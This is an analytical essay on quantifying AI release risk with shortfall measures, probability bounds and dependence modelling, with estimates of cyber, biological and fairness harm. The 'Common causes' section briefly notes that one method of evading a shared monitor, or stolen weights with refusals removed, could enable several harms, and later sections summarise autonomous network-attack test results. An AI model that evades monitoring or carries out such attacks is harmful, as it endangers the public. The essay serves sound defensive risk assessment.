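The ESG risk premium is the buffer required with the rating minus the buffer required without it. In the worked case, it is 0.2 at k = 0, since the holder can withdraw 0.2 instead of 0.4. It rises to 0.67 at k = −0.5 if the bad outcomes coincide. Geissel and Knochenhauer prove that the premium cannot be negative if the rating is independent of the financial value, u2 is zero or negative on average, and a better rating never lowers utility.

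One of their examples is a fixed penalty. They set k = 0 and let u2 be −η (eta) whenever the rating falls below a threshold, which happens with probability P, and 0 otherwise. According to their formula, the required buffer is the buffer for the financial risk alone plus ηP. This is correct for linear u1, where a unit of utility is always worth a dollar. It is not correct in general. With exponential u1, solving E[u(X + m, S)] = 0 gives a premium of

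−(1/γ) ln(1 − γηP)

For small penalties, the two results are close. At γ = 0.05 per $bn, P = 0.1 and η = 50, the printed formula gives $5bn and the exact one $5.75bn. At η = 150, they give $15bn and $27.7bn. At η = 200, γηP reaches 1 and no amount of cash is enough, although the printed formula still gives $20bn. The utility of money, u1, stays below 1/γ = 20 however much cash is added, and the expected penalty is already 20.

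Geissel and Knochenhauer also consider an infinite η, which makes a position unacceptable if it has any chance of a low rating. Applied to deaths from a biological attack, this would prohibit any release unless the developer could show that the probability of such deaths is exactly zero.

### The study of US companies

Geissel and Knochenhauer calculated their measure for 483 large US companies in the S&P 500, using share prices and ESG ratings from October 2021 to January 2025. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best, and set the utility of the median rating at zero. For each company, they simulated 10,000 combinations of return and rating one month ahead and searched for the smallest sufficient m per dollar invested.

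The industrial company 3M had a premium of about 6 cents per dollar because of its poor rating. The toy maker Hasbro, which had one of the best ratings, had a premium of about −2.3 cents. The two companies' returns had developed similarly, and without the rating their required buffers differed by less than a cent. The measure can therefore distinguish companies that look alike financially. But the size of the difference depends on u2, whose parameters Geissel and Knochenhauer chose, so the 6 cents are not an independent estimate of the cost of 3M's poor rating.

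The study is also a weak test of k. A company's rating changed only about ten times in the 40 months, so it is almost constant over a single month. With 3M's rating fixed at its January 2025 level, the premium is about 5.9 cents for k = 1 and 5.3 cents for k = −1. The sign of k would matter far more if two catastrophes could happen together.

Geissel and Knochenhauer then built portfolios from eleven shares, one from each industry sector, with at most 20% in any one share. Each month from June 2023 to January 2025 they chose the portfolio with the lowest risk, once with the rating and once without. Including the rating cut the average proportion of the portfolio in the high ESG risk category from 20% to 4%. The average holding in the oil company Chevron fell from 6.4% to 0.8%, and the holding in American Tower, which had the best rating of the eleven, rose from 0.4% to 18.4%.

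The portfolio that included the rating gained 35% over the period, compared with 47% for the one that ignored it and 26% for equal holdings of all eleven shares. Geissel and Knochenhauer write in their introduction that the better ratings came "without sacrificing returns", but their results section describes "a modest reduction in financial performance". The second description is closer to their numbers, though losing about a quarter of the gain may not be modest. Eleven shares over twenty months is too little data to show whether such a reduction is typical.

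### Cash leaves the other harm as it was

In the condition E[u(X + m, S)] ≥ 0, the buffer m is added only to X. Adding cash to a position in 3M makes the investor richer in every scenario but doesn't change 3M's rating. Other measures add a separate amount to each component before combining them, as in *Dual representations for systemic risk measures*. Geissel and Knochenhauer's measure adds a single amount of money, which has to make up for a bad rating indirectly.

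In the earlier example, the biological attack required a buffer of $14.8bn at γ = 0.05 when its deaths were priced at $140bn. At that γ, the utility of losing $140bn is about −21,900. Suppose the developer gives the deaths exactly this utility but treats them as the separate quantity S, with k = 0 and no other harms. The attack has a probability of 0.001, so the expected utility of the deaths is −21.9. Cash can add at most 20, so no buffer is large enough.

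The two results differ only because of k. With exponential utility, pricing a harm in money and adding it to the other losses is equivalent to setting k = −γ, which is −0.05 here. The factor 1 + k·u2 is then about 1,097 in a year with the attack, so every dollar left in the buffer counts about 1,097 times as much as in a year without the attack. Values of k between −0.05 and 0 give intermediate results.

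| k | Buffer required for the biological attack |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (deaths priced in money) | $14.8bn |
| −0.025 | $24.6bn |
| −0.01 | $45.8bn |
| 0 | No amount is enough |

In the worked case, a negative k raised the requirement when the bad outcomes coincided, but here it lowers the requirement. Both effects occur because money has more weight when the other outcome is bad. That extra weight applies to a financial loss if one occurs at the same time, and otherwise to the unused buffer.

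The extra weight is justified to the extent that money would help after an attack, for example by paying for treatment or supporting the families of the dead. But money can't bring back the dead, and a developer that chooses k = −0.05 assumes that enough of it fully makes up for their deaths. At k = 0, the developer would have to reduce the number of deaths or their probability, which requires a buffer other than cash.

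## What an acceptable expected loss says about the probability of exceeding a threshold

A release that meets the criterion has an acceptable expected severity, averaged over all possible outcomes. Regulators and the public may prefer a limit on the probability that harm exceeds a stated threshold (the exceedance probability). An acceptable average implies an upper limit on this probability, but that limit is often much higher than the true probability.

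### Three ways to exceed a threshold

When a model can cause several harms, "the combined harm exceeds the threshold" can mean that the total loss is too large, that at least one harm passes its own limit, or that several harms pass their limits in the same year. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, uses separate limits. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers events with more than 50 deaths or over $1bn in damage.

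Suppose the developer in the example sets limits of $1bn for cyber losses, 50 for deaths, 10,000 for wrongful refusals and $20bn for the total. The probabilities of breaching the first three limits are 5%, 0.1% and 20%, respectively. If the harms are independent, the chance of breaching at least one of these three in a year is 24.1%, and the chance of breaching at least two is 1.0%. The chance that the total reaches $20bn is only 0.1%. A promise to keep the risk "below 1%" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies the event.

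Shortfall risk applied to the total loss measures only that total. It gives almost no information about wrongful refusals, because even 50,000 of them cost only $0.5bn at the example's prices.

### From expected severity to a probability

Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. If the average is 1, the quantity can be 100 or more in at most 1% of cases, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1.

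The same reasoning works for the severity ℓ(L − m), as long as ℓ is never negative. Whenever the loss exceeds the buffer m by at least c, the severity is at least ℓ(c). These cases contribute at least ℓ(c) × P(L ≥ m + c) to the expected severity, which is at most x0 if the release meets the criterion. Dividing by ℓ(c) gives

P(L ≥ m + c) ≤ x0/ℓ(c)

for every c at which ℓ(c) is above zero. For the exponential function with x0 = 1, this becomes

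P(L ≥ m + c) ≤ exp(−γc)

At γ = 0.05 per $bn, the bound falls by a factor of ten for every $46bn by which the loss exceeds the buffer.

The developer has the whole probability distribution and can calculate the exceedance probability directly, but the bound is useful to an outsider who knows only the buffer and the loss function. A regulator can also use the bound to choose γ. Suppose the regulator wants the probability of losing $100bn or more to be at most 0.1%, and the buffer is $10bn. Setting exp(−90γ) equal to 0.001 gives γ = 0.077. Any release that passes the test at this γ meets the regulator's target if the developer's estimates are right.

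Some releases meet the target but fail the test. In the example, the probability of losing $100bn or more is exactly 0.1%, but at γ = 0.077 the required buffer is about $51bn.

### How tight the bound is

With γ = 0.05 and the required buffer of $15.4bn, the bound works well for the largest losses in the example. It limits the probability of losing $140bn or more to 0.20%, compared with a true probability of 0.1%. The true probability of losing $20bn or more is also 0.1%, but the bound is 79%.

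The bound is weak at $20bn because a loss of that size exceeds the buffer by only $4.6bn and has a severity of only 1.26, so even a large probability of such a loss would fit within the acceptance level. Using the fact that losses cannot be negative lowers the bound from 79% to 67%. The buffer and γ alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a model with a 67% chance of causing a loss of exactly $20bn, and no loss otherwise, would need the same $15.4bn buffer as the example.

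Other averages give better bounds at moderate thresholds. Markov's inequality, applied to the loss itself, bounds the probability of losing t or more by the expected loss divided by t. The expected loss is $0.68bn, so the probability of losing $20bn or more is at most 3.4%.

The buffered probability of exceedance is an even better bound. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) describes it as roughly the proportion of worst outcomes whose average equals the threshold. It is the inverse of expected shortfall, because it starts from an average loss and gives the percentage of worst cases with that average. In the example, the worst 0.93% of years have an average loss of $20bn.

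| Loss of at least | Exponential bound (γ = 0.05) | Bound from the expected loss | Buffered probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | 79% | 3.4% | 0.93% | 0.1% |
| $50bn | 18% | 1.4% | 0.30% | 0.1% |
| $140bn | 0.20% | 0.49% | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Norton and colleagues give a formula for the buffered probability that shows how it relates to shortfall risk. For a threshold t, it is the lowest value, over all a ≥ 0, of

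E[max(a(L − t) + 1, 0)]

The expression inside the expectation is a loss function that is zero for small losses, then rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at the threshold. Any nonnegative convex loss function, once rescaled to equal 1 at the threshold, lies on or above a function of this form. So no such loss function can give a tighter upper bound on the probability of exceeding the threshold than the buffered probability. A developer could not use the expected value of a convex loss function to prove to an outsider that the chance of losing $20bn is below 0.93%, although the true figure is about a ninth of that.

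The ratio of the buffered probability to the plain one depends on the tail of the loss distribution. Norton and colleagues show that for exponentially distributed losses, the ratio is always e (about 2.7). For a Pareto distribution, where the probability of exceeding a given loss falls as a power of that loss, their formulas give a ratio of 4 if the power is 2, and the ratio grows as the power approaches 1. At a power of 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite and the buffered probability is 100% at every threshold.

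Heavy tails cause a more basic problem for exponential shortfall risk. With a Pareto distribution of any power, the expected value of exp(γL) is infinite, so no buffer meets the acceptance level and the bound can't be applied. *Gradient-based Stochastic Optimization of Utility-based Shortfall Risk* (Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat, 2025) extends the measure to losses without an upper limit, but only those for which the expected severity is finite. AI losses have an upper limit because the world contains a finite number of people and a finite amount of property. But with a heavy tail, the required buffer would depend mainly on where the developer places that limit, and few people could estimate the limit with confidence.

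### Limiting only the probability

Value at risk is shortfall risk with a loss function that jumps from 0 to 1. The expected severity is then P(L > m) itself, so the criterion limits that probability to at most x0, without the slack in the bounds above.

However, the step function is not convex, so Gupte and colleagues' proof that a convex loss function makes shortfall risk convex doesn't cover value at risk, which can penalise diversification. Suppose two models each have an independent 0.8% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost $10bn if every customer used that model. With x0 = 1%, serving all customers with one model requires no buffer. Giving each model half of the customers requires $5bn, because the chance of losing at least that much is 1.6%. With the exponential function at γ = 0.05, splitting the customers lowers the required buffer from $104m to $91m.

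Value at risk also ignores the size of rare catastrophes. If a safeguard halves the deaths from a biological attack but the loss exceeds the limit either way, the developer could remove the safeguard without changing the test result. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) makes both criticisms of plain exceedance probabilities and recommends buffered ones instead. According to *On the asymptotic shape of quantile surfaces* (2026), similar objections led the Basel Committee to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, but European insurers still use value at risk under the Solvency II rules.

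For AI releases, a developer could combine the two approaches by using a convex loss function to set the buffer and publishing the probability of exceeding the threshold along with it. The public would get a figure it can understand, and the developer would still have a reason to limit the size of the worst outcomes.

### When the criterion uses a utility function

The multi-attribute version of shortfall risk requires expected utility to be at least zero. Utility can be positive or negative, so Markov's inequality doesn't apply directly, but a similar argument does. Suppose that utility, with the buffer included, never exceeds M and is at most −b in a catastrophe, where M and b are positive. If the catastrophe has probability P, expected utility is at most (1 − P)M − Pb. The criterion requires this to be at least zero, which gives

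P ≤ M/(M + b)

The catastrophe here can be any event with a utility of −b or less, not only a large total loss. It could be more than 50 deaths, for example, or two breaches in the same year. This version can therefore cover all three meanings of exceeding a threshold, if the decision-maker assigns a low enough utility to each event.

The limit M may come from the utility function itself. If the interaction constant k is negative, the ceiling of −1/k that *ESG Risk* gives for each attribute's utility also applies to total utility. If the utility of money is exponential, the second attribute can only lower utility, and k is between −γ and 0, the limit is 1/γ, which is 20 at γ = 0.05. If money is the only attribute, the formula gives the earlier bound, exp(−γc).

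The formula also explains why no amount of cash could offset the risk of the biological attack when k was 0. The deaths had a utility of about −21,900, and cash could add at most 20. The highest acceptable probability is therefore 20/21,900, or 0.091%, which is below the attack's probability of 0.1%.

If utility has no upper limit, the criterion places no limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer counts the benefits of a release and values each dollar equally. A model with a 90% chance of causing a $140bn loss and a 10% chance of producing $1,260bn in benefits has an expected value of zero, so it passes without any buffer. If the possible benefit were large enough, a model with a 99% chance of the same loss would also pass. A developer that includes benefits in the utility function therefore needs to cap them.

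Such a cap gives very large benefits nearly the same utility. At γ = 0.05, a benefit of $100bn has 99% of the highest possible utility, so a model that could produce $1,000bn in medical advances would score hardly any better. Some decision-makers will find this unacceptable. They could leave benefits uncapped and set a separate limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

### What separate estimates imply about combined harm

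A developer may have good estimates of the probability that each harm exceeds its limit and still not know how the harms depend on each other. The separate probabilities still restrict the combined ones. The chance that at least one limit is breached is at least the largest of the separate chances and at most their sum (the union bound). The chance that all the limits are breached together is at most the smallest separate chance. These are known as Fréchet bounds.

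| Event in the example | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one separate limit breached | 20% | 24.1% | 25.1% |
| At least two breached | 0 | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| All three breached | 0 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Total loss of $20bn or more | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Dependence hardly changes the chance of at least one breach, because wrongful refusals account for most of that chance. It has no effect on the chance of breaching the $20bn limit on the total, because only the biological attack can exceed that limit. But it can make a breach of all three limits a hundred times more likely than it would be under independence.

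Dependence between harms also affects the chance that the total loss exceeds the limit when no single harm can exceed it alone. Suppose two harms each have a 1% chance of causing a $6bn loss in a given year, and the limit on the total is $10bn. If the two losses never happen in the same year, the chance of exceeding the limit is zero. If they are independent, it is 0.01%, and if they always happen together, it is 1%. Even if two teams each estimated one harm perfectly, their estimates would not determine which of these probabilities is right.

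The Fréchet problem is to find the possible distributions of a total when only the separate distributions are known. Liu, Liu and Teng (2025), in *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem*, explain that mathematicians solved the case of two quantities in the early 1980s, but that three or more are much harder. Exact worst cases are known only for some types of distribution, and algorithms approximate the rest. Liu and colleagues consider the problem important in finance because firms often collect data on different products separately. Even with joint data, estimates of dependence tend to be inaccurate.

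For shortfall risk with a convex loss function, expected severity is highest when the harms rise and fall together as closely as their separate distributions allow. In the example, the biological attack would happen only in years with the $5bn cyber loss, and that loss would happen only in years with the 50,000 wrongful refusals. The required buffer at γ = 0.05 is then $18.1bn, compared with $15.4bn if the harms are independent. The bound exp(−γc) holds for the $18.1bn buffer however the harms depend on each other, so a developer that holds this amount does not need to know the dependence.

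Value at risk has no such simple worst case. Suppose two harms of $10bn each have a probability of 0.8%, and the chance of losses exceeding the buffer must be no more than 1%. If the harms always coincide, the chance of any loss is 0.8%, so the required buffer is zero. If they never coincide, the chance is 1.6%, so the required buffer is $10bn. Value at risk is therefore lower when both losses occur in the same year, although most people would consider that the worse situation.

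A developer could also hold a separate buffer for each harm. *Multivariate Shortfall Risk Allocation and Systemic Risk* (Armenti, Crépey and colleagues, 2015) studies this arrangement for financial institutions such as clearing houses, which collect a contribution from each member against losses. One of its loss functions adds up the severities of the separate uncovered losses. Suppose the expected total severity is at most x0, severity is never negative, and each breach of a separate limit has a severity of at least K. Then, by Markov's inequality, the chance of at least one breach is at most x0/K, and the chance of at least two is at most x0/(2K).

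But the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related, so the same buffers satisfy this criterion whether the harms occur together or never do. Armenti and colleagues regard such a loss function as too restrictive, and also consider one that adds a term for the severity of the total. With that term, harms that tend to occur together require more buffer. A developer concerned about both single and combined catastrophes would need both terms.

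### Common causes

Cyber, biological and fairness harms come from the same model, and the same safeguards often guard against them, so independence is a doubtful assumption. If the developer relies on one monitoring system to block both cyber and biological misuse, a single method of evading it could enable both. Someone who stole the model's weights could remove its refusals on every topic and would escape the developer's monitoring.

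Suppose such a theft has an annual probability of 0.05% and always leads to both the $5bn cyber loss and the biological attack. The overall probabilities of the two harms remain 5% and 0.1%, so half the risk of a biological attack now comes from theft. The chance of both harms in the same year rises from 0.005% to about 0.053%.

When failures are rare, a shared cause behind a small fraction of each safeguard's failures can account for most of the cases where both fail. If two safeguards each fail with probability 1% and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01%. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each safeguard's failures, that probability rises to 0.11%, and more than 90% of the joint failures come from the shared cause.

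Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme version of this calculation. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together with a probability of one in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai also compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions under which such techniques may fail. They tentatively conclude that many of these conditions affect several techniques, though the techniques differ notably. Their analysis is theoretical, so it gives reasons to expect correlation but doesn't estimate its size.

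Capabilities are another source of dependence. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, which they say is "rarely justified". For example, they say a model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Modelling every relationship would be laborious, since ten parameters form 45 pairs, and the uncertainty in the extra estimates could outweigh the benefit. A developer may do better to model the few common causes, such as theft of the weights, that affect the largest harms, and to use the worst-case buffer for the remaining dependence.

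### Simulating dependent harms

A simulation can estimate the probability of exceeding a threshold when the harms are related in complicated ways. It draws a value for each harm in each of many simulated years and adds up the values for each year. The share of years in which the total exceeds the threshold is the estimated probability. If each harm has its own limit, the share of years with at least one breach, or with several, estimates the probability of that outcome.

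One way to include dependence is to draw the common cause first. For the two $6bn losses, suppose a shared safeguard holds in 90% of years and fails in the other 10%. Each loss has a probability of 0.1% if the safeguard holds and 9.1% if it fails. The overall probability of each loss is still 1%, but the probability of both is 0.083%, about eight times what it would be if the losses were independent.

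If the common causes are unclear, the developer can use a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes copulas for AI risk and demonstrates the approach on a three-stage logistics chain of demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. By Sklar's theorem, every joint distribution consists of its separate distributions and a copula, so different teams can estimate the separate harms before the developer chooses how they depend on each other. For processes that move between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, Perrier suggests Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends on the current one.

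The choice of copula can matter as much as the strength of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the two $6bn losses have a 0.13% chance of coinciding under a Gaussian copula, which is based on the normal distribution. A t-copula with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom makes joint extremes more common, raising the chance to 0.29%. Ordinary years would provide little evidence about which is right, because the two copulas differ mostly in the extremes.

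Estimating the buffer also takes many simulated years when catastrophes are rare. In 1,000 simulated years of the example, there is a 37% chance that the biological attack never appears, and the estimated buffer at γ = 0.05 would then be about $0.6bn instead of $15.4bn. If the attack appears twice, the estimate would be about $24bn. With a million years, the typical error falls to about $0.3bn. Gupte and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss function and the spread of severities, the average error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of draws. Halving the error may therefore take four times as many simulated years.

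More computing power cannot correct for scenarios that the developer left out. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper suggested that many current methods may only produce lower bounds on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A bound calculated from such estimates may be too low, even though the inequality behind it is correct. A risk analysis can leave out a serious scenario even when the physics is well understood. In 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a flow well above that of the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*).

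## Estimating cyber, biological and fairness harm

A simulation of combined harm needs a probability distribution for each harm, but developers mostly have test results, such as the share of hacking exercises that a model completes. Jackson and colleagues point out that such results mainly indicate whether a model has a capability. They don't show how likely people are to misuse it or how much damage would follow. An analyst has to estimate those separately, and the evidence differs greatly between cyber, biological and fairness harm.

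### Six steps from a test score to a loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for making these estimates. The researchers developed it at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

The procedure starts with a set of scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, the categories in the paper allow 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues keep the ones that look plausible and resemble past incidents, then add a few with novel features. This favours attacks that are already common, which they think may be justified for a twelve-month forecast.

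In the second step, the analyst models each scenario with four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. An attempt usually has to get through several stages, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage. Modest help at every stage can therefore have a large effect. If an attack has four stages and AI raises the chance of passing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of passing all four rises from 6% to 13%. If AI also increases the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker by 20% each, expected harm roughly triples.

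The third step is to estimate the baseline, the risk without AI, from incident reports and historical frequencies. Experts then review the numbers. To test whether one cybersecurity expert was reading critically, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. He was only one reviewer, but the result suggests that cyber experts know enough about past attacks to notice a wrong number.

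Fourth, the analyst chooses indicators of what the AI model can do. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The best models must still score well below perfect, researchers must accept the benchmark as a sound measure, and its tasks must resemble part of the attack. Benchmarks can quickly stop meeting the first condition. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles used in SaferAI's cyber work, no longer meets it because the top score is now about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues.

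The fifth step connects the benchmark to the risk model. Experts imagine an AI model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with access to that model would be to develop a certain type of malware. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those bounds. They can revise their answers after discussing them.

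A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also used a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts. Its answers followed a similar trend to those of one of two human groups, but were much more sceptical than human experts' answers about whether an AI model with top scores on Cybench would be useful to real attackers. Simulation saves expert time, but the choice between human and simulated experts may change the result.

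The last step is a simulation. The analyst fits a probability distribution to each expert's estimates, draws a value for every quantity in the risk model and calculates the harm. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of results. Each repetition takes all its values from the same expert, so it never combines one expert's view of the attackers with another's view of the damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine cyberattack scenarios. Anterola and colleagues note that human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

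A developer can't put the results of such a simulation directly into the formula for shortfall risk. The simulation varies the estimates but not the random outcomes within a year, so it gives a distribution of average annual harm. Suppose every expert agreed that the biological attack in the three-harm example has a probability of 0.1% and would cost $140bn. Every draw would then give an average harm of $0.14bn, and using that as the loss would give a required buffer of $0.14bn. The correct buffer at γ = 0.05 is $14.8bn.

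Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when extreme losses are relatively common, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately. It would help to add a second layer of simulation that generates many individual years for each set of estimates, some with a successful attack and most without. They mention this as a possible extension but left it out to keep the method simple.

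### Cyber harm

Anterola and colleagues used the same structure to estimate how much cyber harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add if it were open to the public. For each type of attack, expected annual harm is

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the average damage from a success.

Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of $500bn of cybercrime damage per year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100bn to $1tn. It comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined victim surveys from the UK and the US with data on security spending. The total includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Victims reported only $16.6bn in losses to the FBI in 2024, but Anterola and colleagues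 treat that figure as a lower bound because many victims never report a loss.

They divided the $500bn among ten types of attack in five tiers of attacker skill, then estimated what AI would add to each. For phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, or $80bn a year. They assumed that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of the added attempts succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2bn.

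| Attacker tier | Types of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, common malware | $120bn | $26.4bn |
| 2 | Email fraud, ransomware against smaller firms | $140bn | $23.25bn |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150bn | $18.0bn |
| 4 | Attacks through unknown flaws or suppliers | $60bn | $0.24bn |
| 5 | Attacks on infrastructure or a whole country | $30bn | $0.01bn |
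| Total | | $500bn | $67.9bn |

Of the $67.9bn, $49.65bn comes from the two lowest tiers, which consist mainly of frequent, low-skill attacks. The total is about 150 times the expected cyber loss in the three-harm example. If that total were right, the required buffer for cyber harm alone would be at least $67.9bn, because exponential shortfall risk with an acceptance level of 1 is never lower than the expected loss.

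Test results affect only the third tier of the estimate, attacks on large companies. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, in six of ten runs, so Anterola and colleagues set the success rate for this tier at 60%. If the model had failed every run, their estimate would still be $49.9bn. Ten runs are also too few for a precise rate. The 95% interval is about 26% to 88%, which would put the third tier's contribution between $8bn and $26bn.

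A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built The Last Ones, notes that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the success rate by multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack, which gave 8.4%. At that rate, the third tier would add about $2.5bn instead of $18bn. They describe the discrepancy as an open question.

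Anterola and colleagues assumed most of their other inputs, including the extra attempts in each tier and most of the success rates. They chose the ten baseline amounts to add up to $500bn, so the large share of low-skill attacks is an assumption too. They left the simulation step for later work, so the results are point estimates. Changing only the baseline, from one end of its 90% interval to the other, moves the added harm from $13.6bn to $135.8bn. They warn against using the numbers for release decisions without independent validation. Their firmer conclusion is that public access to such a model would add more than $1bn of expected harm a year.

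AI can also improve defence by finding flaws for defenders to repair and helping them detect attacks, but the $67.9bn total does not account for this. If AI prevented half of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $43.1bn.

But the calculation also leaves out a possible increase in harm, because it counts only additional attempts and people who would have attacked anyway could use the model too. If their success rates in the three lowest tiers rose to the levels assumed for the new attempts, the added harm would be about $164bn. This estimate therefore depends more on which attackers are included than on the test result.

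Capabilities have advanced considerably since then. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that the two models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every completed run without human help. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately include a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an infrastructure fault stopping the other run. Even 12 successes out of 12 are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

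The test conditions helped the models. The institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). A member of the public would face those safeguards, and a real company might notice the attack and respond.

Raising the success rate against large companies from 60% to 100% would increase the July estimate only from $67.9bn to $79.9bn, because the estimate assumes a fixed number of extra attempts. For ransomware at large companies, it assumes 5,000 a year. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9. 5,000 such attempts would cost $250,000, which a single criminal group could afford. Anterola and colleagues recognise that autonomous attacks could make the number of attempts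 depend more on AI capability than on the number of attackers. The December results make that more plausible, so the assumed number of attempts may now need updating more than the success rate does.

Defenders may also react. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. If they improve their security, each attempt will be less likely to succeed. An estimate of cyber harm can therefore become too high or too low within months.

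### Biological harm

Anterola and colleagues used the same formula for biological attacks, with casualties instead of dollars, but did not put numbers into it. They explain that nobody can observe any of the three quantities. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can refine their estimates for biological attacks but have no outcomes to check them against, whereas analysts can use reports of real breaches to correct wrong estimates about cyberattacks.

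The absence of attacks gives only a loose upper limit on their annual probability. Even thirty years without one would rule out only probabilities above about 10%, with 95% confidence. The developer must also estimate how much a release would increase the probability, which is even harder.

Tests of AI models cover some parts of an attack much better than others. Some stages depend mainly on information, while others require materials and practical laboratory skill. AI models already score very highly on some tests of biological knowledge. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. But if an attack has to pass every stage, help with information can raise its overall probability of success by only a limited amount. For example, if AI raised the chance of passing one stage from 50% to 100%, the probability of the whole attack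 succeeding would only double.

Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on this limit. An attacker may have more than one way through a difficult stage, and laboratory automation could make practical skill less important. They found no biological test that covers the whole process, leaves room for scores to rise and is widely accepted by researchers. The closest are Anthropic's trials of how much its models improve people's plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the ratio rose to 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic didn't publish confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

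Knowing the answer to a question is also different from doing the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. Independent assessors judged the results. Earlier studies of practical laboratory work had involved ten or fewer people or covered only a short period. In this trial, AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

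This is better evidence about practical help than any knowledge test, but it does not show that AI has no effect. If 10% of novices would succeed without AI and 20% with it, a trial that split 153 people about equally into two groups would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Even if the developer knew exactly how much the models help novices, it would still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die.

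Experts will therefore have to estimate most of the numbers. Anterola and colleagues found no published study in which experts used a method validated by several companies to estimate AI's effect on every stage against an explicit baseline. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on one. If it succeeds, developers will at least be able to use the same estimates and see where experts disagree.

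### Fairness harm

Neither general approach to risk modelling covers fairness. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method is valid for bias, and Jackson and colleagues leave algorithmic bias out of their research agenda. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) instead measure how harmful a model's answers are. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models, and three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 1 on bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, which includes factual accuracy.

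To combine the four scores, Abhishek and colleagues treat them like the failure probabilities of four components:

H = 1 − (1 − h1)(1 − h2)(1 − h3)(1 − h4)

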